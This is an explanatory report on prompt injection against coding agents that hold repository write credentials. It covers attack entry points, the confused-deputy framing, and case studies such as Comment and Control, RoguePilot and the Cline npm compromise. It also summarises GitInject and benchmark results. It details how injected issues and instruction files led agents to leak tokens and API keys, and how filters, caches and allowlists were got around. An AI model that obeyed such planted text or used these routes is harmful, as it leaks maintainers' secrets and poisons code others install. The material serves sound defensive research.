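# Can a coding agent with repository write credentials be made safe against prompt injection?

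## What can a coding agent with write credentials do, and what would count as safe?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on software. It reads and edits files, runs commands and, if its owner allows it, publishes the result. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. Most software projects keep their code in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change, and store the shared copy on a code host such as GitHub. To publish its work there, an agent needs a write credential, which is a token or key that the code host accepts as authority to change the repository.

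The security problem is that a coding agent reads bug reports, documentation, third-party code and program output, and strangers can write much of that text. Prompt injection is text placed in this material that makes the model follow the attacker's wishes instead of the user's. If the agent can only answer questions, the result is usually a bad answer, but if it has a write credential, the damage can reach code that other people install.

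### The agent loop

The model only produces text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, does the rest: it builds the model's context, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, and other agents work in much the same way:

1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the working folder, and the user's request.
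2. The model reads the context and returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to open a file, say, or to run a command.
3. The harness runs the tool call, if its permission rules allow it.
4. The harness appends the output to the context and queries the model again.

The loop stops when the model returns an answer without a tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session in which the user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the test suite and finds three failures. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, reruns the tests, and reports that all three pass. The user typed one sentence, and nearly everything else the model read came from the repository or the test runner.

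Text that enters the context also tends to stay there. Bolin notes that each new prompt begins with the whole previous prompt, so a line the agent read in its first minute is still in the prompt when the model chooses what to publish an hour later, unless the harness has compressed a long conversation.

Step 3 turns text into action. Anthropic's list of built-in tools includes one that runs shell commands, scripts and operations in git, the program most projects use to record changes. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) point out that an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a repository's history or install packages, all with the user's privileges.

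### Where strangers' text gets in

In a session that a developer starts, Bouras and colleagues treat the developer's request, the system prompt the developer configured and the developer's private settings as trusted. They treat file contents, command output and any configuration file that a repository contributor can modify as untrusted.

An attacker's text can therefore reach the agent in many ways. Anyone with an account can usually file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, or send a pull request, which is a proposed change with a written description. Injected text can also appear in a README file, which explains the project to newcomers, or in instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which hold guidance for agents. The harness loads instruction files automatically, so an attacker who can edit one doesn't need to wait for the agent to open it. Comments inside source code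 enter the context when the agent reads the file. Test output is the least obvious route. A test is a program that can print anything, and the text it prints may come from a dependency, which is a package of somebody else's code that the project uses.

The location of injected text affects how often an agent follows it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted identical text in different files and counted only the runs in which the agent had read it. An agent built on GPT-5.4 followed the text 2.6 times more often on average from a README or TODO file than from a code or data file. But two of the seven planted requests account for nearly all of the gap (86% and 79% compliance from the README, against 19% and 11% from a code file), and a request to delete files failed from every location.

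Bouras and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a smaller model, qwen3.5-flash, under one task-specific permission policy. The planted action ran in 11 of 15 trials from AGENTS.md, 7 of 15 from the README, and 4 of 15 each from source comments and test output. Fifteen trials per location is a small sample, and they warn against reading much into single cells. Still, neither study supports guarding only issues.

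### From an edit to a release

A hijacked agent with a write credential can do different things at different steps of the project's workflow. The steps below are in their usual order.

| Step | What happens | What a write credential adds |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Git records a set of edits, with a short message, in the copy on the agent's own machine. | Nothing. A commit needs no credential, and nobody else can see it yet. |
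| Branch | Git starts a separate line of commits, so that unfinished work does not disturb the main version. | Nothing on the local machine. On the code host, power to create, change or delete branches. |
| Push | Git sends commits to the code host. | The right to push at all. The host asks for the credential here. |
| Pull request | A contributor proposes that the project take a branch's commits into its main version, and others review them. | Power to open and edit proposals in the name of the credential's owner. |
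| Merge | The host adds the commits to the main version. | Power to merge, unless the project's rules demand a reviewer's approval or passing tests. |
| Continuous integration (CI) | Automated jobs build, test or release the code when the repository changes. | Indirect power: a push can start jobs, and those jobs may hold secrets of their own. |

A code host can grant some of these powers and withhold others, so "write credential" covers a range of access. The weakest write credentials add little, since a stranger without one can already propose a change to a public project from a copy of it. With the credential, the proposal comes from inside the repository and under the maintainer's name.

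CI deserves the most attention. The instructions for CI jobs are usually ordinary files in the repository, so an edit to the repository can also change how its code is tested and released. The agent may also run inside a CI job. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the company's own agent product, states that by default everything in such a job shares one trust domain, with tokens stored where every process on the machine can see them.

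### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example. A recruiter's system uses a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The applicant never accesses the system directly, but the model treats part of the CV as an instruction when all of it should be data.

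Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which separates the command from the data so that the database never executes the data. David C argues that no such cure exists for language models, because a model uses all its input in the same way, to predict the next token (fragment of text).

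The input does carry labels. In Codex, Bolin explains, each item in the prompt has a role, such as system, developer or user, which indicates how much weight the item should have. But a model can judge a passage's role by its style instead of its label. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect which role the model was attributing to a piece of text. They used identical passages under different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when every line was labeled as user text. These figures come from one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the paper reports the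 same pattern in others. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers showed the least role confusion to 70% where they showed the most.

When someone without authority can steer a program that has it, the program is called a confused deputy. The problem is old, and its name comes from a story in Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed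 the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

Hardy argued that the compiler failed because it drew authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to keep them apart. He also noted that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave it the extra permission. Similarly, an agent that has summarised issues harmlessly for months becomes a different risk when its owner adds a write credential, even though the model hasn't changed.

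The compiler relied on ambient authority, which lets a program use a resource just by naming it, because the program's account already has access. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares this to a door with no key that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions and most coding agents work this way. The model names a file, repository or web address, and the harness accesses it with the user's privileges.

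Hardy's remedy was to replace names with capabilities, a kind of key that both identifies one resource and authorises its use. The compiler would hold one key for the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. Miller and colleagues add that this works only if the program keeps track of which key serves which purpose. A compiler can do that because its code is fixed. A language model chooses its next action from a context in which the maintainer's purpose and the stranger's purpose are both text, and it can't be relied on to keep them separate. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

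The confused deputy analogy is imperfect. *Silent Egress* (2026) observes that the classical deputy is unsure which principal it serves, whereas an agent is unsure what its principal intended. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term only when the user giving the command lacks permission for the action, as when an employee asks an office agent for everyone's salaries. That definition excludes the case of a maintainer who asks for a bug fix, because the maintainer is allowed to push to the repository. Hardy's broader sense fits, because the stranger who wrote the injected text is not allowed to push and uses the maintainer's permission through the agent.

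### With and without a sandbox

An unsandboxed agent runs commands with all the file, process and network access of the account that started it. This access is risky but also convenient, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* promotes the agent as able to help with anything the user can do from the command line.

On a developer's laptop, that account can usually reach much more than the task requires, including other repositories, saved logins, and keys to other machines. GitHub lists configuration files, SSH keys (files that prove a user's identity to a remote machine), data about running processes, and job logs among the places where an injected agent with a shell could look for secrets. So even if the maintainer meant to give the agent only a narrow token, the agent can also use any broader login saved where the account can read it.

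A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, processes and network that a program can reach. Agents with and without a sandbox need to be judged separately, because good results with one are no evidence that the same agent is safe without it, and a sandbox might have prevented a disaster that happened on an unrestricted laptop. What the sandbox covers also needs to be checked for each product. The one Bolin describes covers only Codex's own shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

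### One issue, three attacks

In a hypothetical case, a maintainer looks after a small open-source library that parses dates, and a few thousand other projects install it. A stranger files an issue reporting that the leap-year test fails. The maintainer confirms the failure and asks a coding agent to fix it and open a pull request. The agent runs on the maintainer's laptop and holds a write credential for the repository. To do the job, it only needs to read the issue, the source and the test, run the tests, edit the date code, commit, push a new branch and open the pull request.

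The issue describes a real bug, but it also contains text that a person would overlook and that the harness passes to the model with the rest. An attacker could use that text to pursue any of three goals.

One is credential theft, which means obtaining a secret for use elsewhere. The agent has to reach a secret and then send it out. It could do this through a suspicious upload, but GitHub notes that an agent could also encode secrets in public issues, pull requests or comments. The leap-year fix may still be good, and the repository may show no sign of trouble. Once the attacker has the secret, limits on the agent no longer help.

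The attacker may instead want an out-of-scope write, which is a change the task did not require. The agent might alter a release job or another repository that the same credential can access. No secret has to leave the machine, because the agent itself uses the credential. GitHub gives a milder example, in which a flood of pointless issues and pull requests wears out the maintainers.

The last goal is an in-scope harmful change, meaning harmful code in a place the agent is allowed to edit. Here the agent edits the date code, as the maintainer asked, and the test passes, but the edit also introduces a weakness. A rule that blocks dangerous-looking files or commands would not block this edit, because every operation was on the list of things the job needs. Bouras and colleagues open their paper with a similar case, in which planted test output is made to look like a notice from the project's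 own automation and includes a request for a new signing key in an ordinary source file.

### Three standards of safety

People who ask whether the maintainer's agent is safe may have quite different tests in mind.

The strictest standard is that no injection ever succeeds. David C thinks this may never be attainable, partly because an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. Testing cannot establish it, because a model that resists every attack tried may still fail against another. In a set of office-style tasks, Guo and colleagues found that three stock attacks on GPT-5.4 failed every time, but an attacker model they had trained against the older GPT-4o succeeded in 33.3% of 30 test cases.

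A second standard allows for some injections succeeding but requires that none can do more than a stated bound permits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes injection analysis, which covers what can reach the agent, from containment, which covers what the affected process can reach afterwards. David C's practical way to find the bound is to assume the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and work out the worst case, which is very bad for the maintainer's laptop.

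These two standards gave very different results in an experiment by Bouras and colleagues. Their permission checker, CapScope, fixes what the whole task may do before any agent reads the repository's contents, and gives each sub-agent only some of those permissions. The model still proposed the planted action in 34 of 75 runs, so the system failed badly by the strictest standard. But the action went through in only 3 runs, against 47 of 75 with ambient authority. In those 3, the harness had granted the permission that the action used, so the attack succeeded without exceeding the limits. Bouras and colleagues say plainly that limiting which effects an agent can cause does not make the permitted ones safe.

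The remaining standard is that the expected loss is acceptable. Roughly,

$$L = N \times q \times s \times c$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks a year, $q$ the chance that a task meets planted text, $s$ the chance that the text works, and $c$ the average cost when it does. Ruling out every injection means $s = 0$. A bound works on $c$. With invented numbers, suppose 2,000 tasks a year, planted text in one task out of 1,000, and a 5% success rate. That gives one successful injection every ten years. If the worst the agent can do is open silly pull requests that take $500 of somebody's time to clear up, the expected loss is $50 a year and hardly anyone would care. If it can poison a release at a cost of $2 million, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, from exactly the same model with exactly the same resistance to injection.

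These inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. Attackers choose their targets, so $q$ will rise with the value of what the agent can reach, and $s$ will rise as attackers practise. Most of $c$ also falls on the projects that install the date library rather than on the maintainer, and nobody asked those projects' developers whether the risk was acceptable.

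## What has happened when injected agents had credentials within reach?

Most known cases involve GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. A maintainer writes a workflow, a file that defines the jobs GitHub runs when something happens in the repository, such as a stranger opening an issue. GitHub starts a temporary machine for the job and gives it a token for the repository. If the job runs an agent, the machine usually also holds an API key, which pays for the model. These setups are common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's agent for Actions, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

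### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on three agents that run in GitHub Actions. He found the first case alone and worked on the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. He called the attack Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that criminals use to control hacked machines, because GitHub carried both the attacker's instructions and the stolen secrets. The details below come from Guan's write-up, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026).

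| | Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Copilot Agent (GitHub) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's job | Checks pull requests for security flaws | Works on issues | Writes code for an issue and opens a pull request |
| Where the text was | Pull request title | Issue title and comments | Hidden part of an issue |
| What started the agent | The pull request itself | The issue or comment itself | A maintainer assigning the issue to it |
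| Secrets it gave up | Anthropic API key, GitHub token | Gemini API key | Two GitHub tokens, a Copilot token, a one-time job code |
| How they got out | Review comment or job log | Public issue comment | File in a pull request |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

All three were demonstrations, and the researchers reported them to the vendors.

In the Anthropic case, little except the model's own judgement could have stopped the attack. The harness pasted the title straight into the prompt, put no limit on the agent's tools, and let every command inherit all the secrets in the job's environment. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs started by a pull request from a fork (a stranger's copy of the repository), so an outsider could use this attack only where the maintainer had changed that default. Some maintainers do, because an AI reviewer can't run without its API key.

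GitHub had done more to protect Copilot, with three defences around the agent's commands. A filter removed secrets from the environment in which the commands ran, but the agent could still read them from other processes on the same machine. A scanner checked each commit for secrets, but it recognised only their usual formats. The network allowlist didn't help because it had to include GitHub, where the agent publishes its work. The maintainer who assigned the issue couldn't see the injected instructions, because GitHub's web page doesn't display the part of the issue that held them.

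The vendors' fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It then blocked the one command Guan had used and added security advice to the documentation. Google added warnings to the system prompt and left the agent's tools unchanged, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's action should still work in principle with different text, though he hadn't attempted a full bypass. GitHub first closed his report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this. GitHub reopened the report, paid him, and called the exposure an architectural limitation.

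None of the three companies published an advisory or requested an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, according to Highload's *Дослідники легко зламали агентів, підключених до GitHub Actions. Компанії не афішують проблему*, a Ukrainian article relaying The Register's reporting. Guan worried that people running a vulnerable version might never find out. Even after these fixes, Novee Security used public issues to get credentials or code execution from agents made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*.

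### Hosted workspaces and laptops

An agent that a developer starts by hand can have the same problem. GitHub Codespaces gives developers a ready-made workspace on GitHub's machines. In February 2026 the company Orca Security described a flaw in Codespaces that it named RoguePilot. When a developer opened a workspace from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's text, and hidden instructions in that text could make it leak the workspace's repository token without the developer asking Copilot anything. Orca's attack was also a demonstration, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed the flaw after Orca reported it.

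In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that pays for reports of AI vulnerabilities, demonstrated the attack on a developer's own machine. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes how Claude Code worked on a repository that looked clean, which gave the attacker a reverse shell, a connection that provides a command line on the developer's computer. The attacker no longer needs the agent after that and can use everything the developer's account can reach.

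### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about 5 million installs by the project's own count. In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool. This is the only case here known to have reached people outside the research.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and Claude had shell access. In *Post-mortem*, written for the project, Rizwan (2026) compares this to giving every GitHub user shell access. The job could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not push code and held none of the keys that Cline used to publish releases.

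The issue job did not have the publishing keys, but it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. A cache stores downloaded packages for later jobs to reuse. Someone who controlled the issue job could put altered packages there, and the nightly job would load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing keys. The nightly job's keys could also publish the main product, because the registries tied them to the publisher or to a package that both versions shared. As Willison (2026) notes, withholding the keys from the issue job limited what an injection could do directly, and the shared cache was the way around that limit.

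Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) found this path and tested the injection on a copy of the repository, where Claude ran the planted code in every attempt. He reported it privately on 1 January and followed up by email and direct message until 7 February without a useful answer. He published *Clinejection* on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within half an hour. Cline then replaced its publishing keys, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of the tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines. That version stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays the vendor grith.ai's estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

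The first-hand accounts make the misuse of the token certain, the cache tampering probable, and the injection likely but unproven. The headline of that article goes further and states as fact that an injected issue title started the attack. Rizwan describes how an attacker could have used the issue job and confirms that a third party published with the exposed token, but does not show how that party got it. Khan found nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February that had failed in a way typical of cache tampering, possibly done with a tool that he had published himself. He calls it "unclear" whether the intruder came in through the issue agent, although he considers that the most obvious path.

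The harm was mild, mostly because the intruder chose not to ship malware, which the same token would have allowed. Rizwan reports that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that the rest of the package was identical to the previous release. Cline has since dropped the AI issue jobs, stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular workflow run.

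### Untrusted text, a secret and a way out

In each demonstration, the agent read text that a stranger could write, could reach a secret, and had some way to send data out. Isbarov and colleagues use Simon Willison's name for this combination, the "lethal trifecta". Any one of the three is harmless enough on its own. For example, a review agent that reads hostile pull requests but has no access to secrets cannot leak any.

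An attack can expose secrets that the maintainer never gave the agent. In the Copilot attack they came from neighbouring processes, and in Cline's case a shared cache exposed publishing keys that belonged to a different job. The route by which secrets leave is also easy to miss, because in all three Comment and Control attacks they left in an ordinary product of the agent's work.

### GitInject

Isbarov and colleagues tested this kind of attack more systematically. Their framework, GitInject, creates a real but disposable repository, installs a real workflow, delivers the planted text and checks the result. They tried eleven attacks, five times each, on workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack, but by no means all of the attacks worked. Credential theft succeeded in 5 of the 10 combinations of attack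 and workflow tested.

The attack's entry point made a large difference. Six of the nine models in the main comparison refused every attack placed in a pull request description or an issue, but seven followed at least one placed in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The workflow copies the proposed change onto the machine before the review starts, including any instruction file a stranger has added, and the harness loads that file as if the project's owner had written it. In one matched pair of attacks on three Gemini models, a request for Google's API key failed in all five runs per model when it was in the description and succeeded in all five when it was in the instruction file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both.

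The repository token was often easy to find. GitHub's standard step for copying a repository onto the machine saves the token in the project's local git settings so that later commands can push, and an agent that can read files can read it there. A one-line setting stops the step from saving the token. This alone defeated three of the nine attacks that came through pull requests, without hurting the agent's ordinary reviews. Limiting the agent's tools alone defeated four. Combining both measures with the removal of Markdown files left two attacks working, but the agent could then do only four of the five ordinary review tasks. Only a filter that also refused strangers' pull requests stopped all nine attacks, and it left the agent able to do three of the five tasks.

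Four of the attacks that still work when tools are limited don't involve secrets. They persuade the reviewer to approve a flawed change, so there is no command to block.

Isbarov and colleagues also checked whether three existing simulated benchmarks would have caught the attacks, using 69 cases with known live results. Of the 14 attacks that had succeeded live, AgentDojo missed 10 and the other two benchmarks missed all 14, because a simulated machine has no leftover token for the agent to find. Live testing can also show that an outsider's attack fails on a workflow that looks vulnerable. In one trial, planted test output made Claude move a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs when the repository's owner opened the pull request. When an outsider opened it, the job never started, because GitHub leaves out information about forks that the workflow required.

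These results come from fully automated workflows, in which no maintainer approves a run first. Isbarov and colleagues also changed the trigger of the Google workflow to let strangers' pull requests reach its secrets, so the version they tested was more exposed than the one Google publishes. With only five runs, they calculate, an attack that failed every time could still have a success rate of up to 43%.

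### How often strangers try it

The best evidence on actual attempts comes from Nakibly and Babo's *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026). They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an agent receives in full. The sample includes every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, plus a less complete archive from as early as August 2025. Language models screened the 4.9 million items with hidden text, a further check removed text copied from the projects' own templates, and people read the remaining 5,251 items. The models had labelled 1,019 of these items as attacks, but the human readers confirmed only 32 of those.

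The final set contained 2,281 items of hidden text addressed to AI, or about 16 per million, and few were hostile. The table gives each author's relationship to the project.

| Purpose of the text | Owner, member or collaborator | Contributor | No connection | Bot, deleted or unavailable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate the project's own agents | 1,135 | 299 | 3 | 82 | 1,519 |
| Steer what an AI writes | 132 | 181 | 29 | 32 | 374 |
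| Restrict or expose agents | 146 | 150 | 34 | 15 | 345 |
| Attack somebody else's agent | 6 | 0 | 29 | 8 | 43 |

Most hidden text consists of messages between projects and their own agents. An agent might post an invisible note to claim an issue so that others leave it alone. Nakibly and Babo point out that anyone who can comment can imitate such a note. They found no attacker copying a project's real notes, but 47 of the notes recorded an approval or a skipped check, which an attacker would have good reason to forge.

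Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets. Another 16 tried to get the agent to do some side task, and 11 of those came from one account and tried to make other people's agents promote that account's repositories. The remaining 8 tried to forge an agent's verdict, such as a triage decision. The attackers were selective. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and 9 named the target agent's own tools or output fields, which suggests that the attacker had read the workflow first. Some of the attackers may be security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an exploit ran, and the typical account was nearly three years old. Nakibly and Babo count these as attacks anyway, because such a service can receive a real secret.

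The average rate is about one attack in 3.3 million items, far below the one in 1,000 assumed in the invented loss estimate for the date library. At that rate, an agent that reads 2,000 items a year would encounter a hidden attack about once in 1,650 years. But the average is a poor guide to the risk for a prominent project. Google's Gemini CLI repository received four attacks between March and August 2026. The count is also a lower bound because it excludes attacks in visible text, such as a pull request title like the one in Guan's first attack. Old attacks also remain a risk. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online and unchanged, some in issues that maintainers had closed.

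Nakibly and Babo did not establish whether any of the 43 had worked on a live project. They replayed each one against five current models with simulated tools and recorded one response per model. Four models never carried out the planted request, but one of these, Claude Opus 5.5, returned no answer in 22 cases, which would also leave the maintainer's task undone. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, complied fully or partly with 8 of the 43, including 4 of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. It was the smallest and fastest model tested, and a maintainer who wants an agent to read every new issue has an obvious reason to pick a model like that.

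## Can the model or a human approver stop an injection?

Suppose the maintainer's agent has read the stranger's issue, and the planted text is in its context. The model may ignore the text. If it doesn't, a classifier (a program, often a second language model, that sorts inputs into categories such as safe and unsafe) may flag the text or block the resulting command. If the harness asks for permission before running a command, the maintainer can refuse. Each defence depends on a judgement about a particular text or action, so each has an error rate, which an attacker can try to raise.

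### Training the model

Developers train models against injection by putting attacks into practice tasks. In a typical task, the user asks for a bug fix, and a file or command output contains an instruction to do something else. Training rewards the model for finishing the fix and ignoring the injected instruction. The harness can help by marking which text comes from outside. Microsoft's spotlighting is one such technique, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a way to isolate untrusted inputs.

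A coding agent can't simply learn to ignore instructions in files and issues, because the maintainer wants it to follow the build steps in the README, the house rules in AGENTS.md and the issue's directions for reproducing the bug. It has to learn to judge, roughly, whether the user would want a particular instruction followed. If it judges wrongly, it may carry out the attacker's request, or it may refuse a legitimate instruction and leave the job undone. This may be why instruction files were such an effective entry point in the GitInject tests, since they are where real instructions are most to be expected.

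### What the developers' tests show

Developers report injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. The tests usually measure how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The security firm Gray Swan runs one such benchmark, and *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its results for Claude Opus 5 and several other models. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that may not contain the same attacks. The Opus 4.6 figures come from that model's February 2026 system card, as VentureBeat reported them.

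| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, constrained environment | | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
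| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan | | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan | | 20.0% within 15 |

Only one row is specifically about coding, and it has the best result. According to SuperAlign, a website that summarises the card, the tests of Opus 4.6 used an attack tool called Shade, and the agent in the coding test had terminal tools. The agent resisted every attempt, even with no safeguards around the model. But when the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases within 200 attempts, and Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced that only to 57.1%. Each score applies to a model in one environment, so a maintainer whose agent also uses a web browser can't rely on the coding row.

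Browser results have since improved a great deal. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

Claude Opus 5.5 is the most recent model with published results. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 22 September, it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant overall. Better scores on planted text evidently don't make a model more careful about everything, because the card also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared and was more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions.

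### What repeated attempts do

A stranger who can file one issue can file another. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

because the attacker fails overall only by failing every time. At $p = 1\%$ and $n = 100$ this comes to $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The 1% is a realistic figure. Anthropic reported that rate for an attacker who combined several known techniques, and PYMNTS describes it as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. At the 0.2% that Gray Swan measured for Opus 5, the formula gives 18% for 100 attempts.

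The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which the published results contradict. For Opus 4.5, a 4.7% chance per attempt should produce a 38% chance of success within 10 attempts and more than 99% within 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. These results would fit well if 37% of the scenarios were immune to everything in the attack set and each attempt worked 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. That would yield 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for 10 and 63% for 100. Other mixtures would fit these three numbers too, but whenever some scenarios are harder to attack than others, the formula with the average $p$ overstates the chance of an eventual success.

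The formula can also understate the risk, because the attempts may not be independent. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

If a stranger posts the same injection in 1,000 repositories that all use the same model, a 0.2% success rate would give an 86% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. But identical text tends to have similar effects on identical models, so the real outcome may be closer to a small chance of a very large number of successes. That is arguably worse for the projects that install the affected code.

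### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks can make it look much better than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules), using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

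*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a review of 78 studies, reports a similar result, with adaptive attacks succeeding against state-of-the-art defences more than 85% of the time. Many of those studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so it would be a mistake to apply the 85% figure to Opus 5. A safer conclusion is that a low attack success rate means little until someone has tried hard to raise it against that particular defence.

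The newest test of complete coding agents only partly meets this standard. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each against every model, in Claude Code and in Codex. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

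In Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier approves actions in place of the user, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of them succeeded in Codex's equivalent mode, Auto-review, and 19.03% succeeded with no restrictions.

Without auto mode, injections against the Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If all three models faced all 720 attempts, that is two successes in 2,160. The drop from two to zero with auto mode is almost no evidence of auto mode's effect, because the models were already stopping nearly every attempt without it.

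The test doesn't show whether the newer models would stop an attack tuned to them, because Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model that sometimes succeeded against GPT-5.4 where the stock attacks had all failed, which is a reason for caution.

The test also covered only 72 scenarios, which were repeated to make 720 runs. Zero successes in 720 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. Because these runs were repeats, the test can't rule out that about 4% of similar scenarios contain an attack that works. The comparison with OpenAI may also be out of date, since Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. Anthropic adds that the test left out both companies' own browser protections.

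### How the user's request changes the odds

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the user's request and keeps the attack the same, whereas most tests do the opposite. Its benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), consists of 20 real repositories in four programming languages. Zhu and colleagues planted code in each that tries to send a secret to an outside server, and they counted an attack as successful if the secret reached a dummy server they had set up. They used two versions of the planted code, one more visible than the other.

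They then combined four tasks, four ways of wording the request and three sets of additional instructions for the agent, for a total of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4. To get realistic wording, they collected screenshots of people's prompts from social media and grouped them by style.

The task mattered most.

| What the user asked for | Attacks that succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
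| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1–50.0% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2–28.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 11.9–18.2% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 6.4–11.5% |

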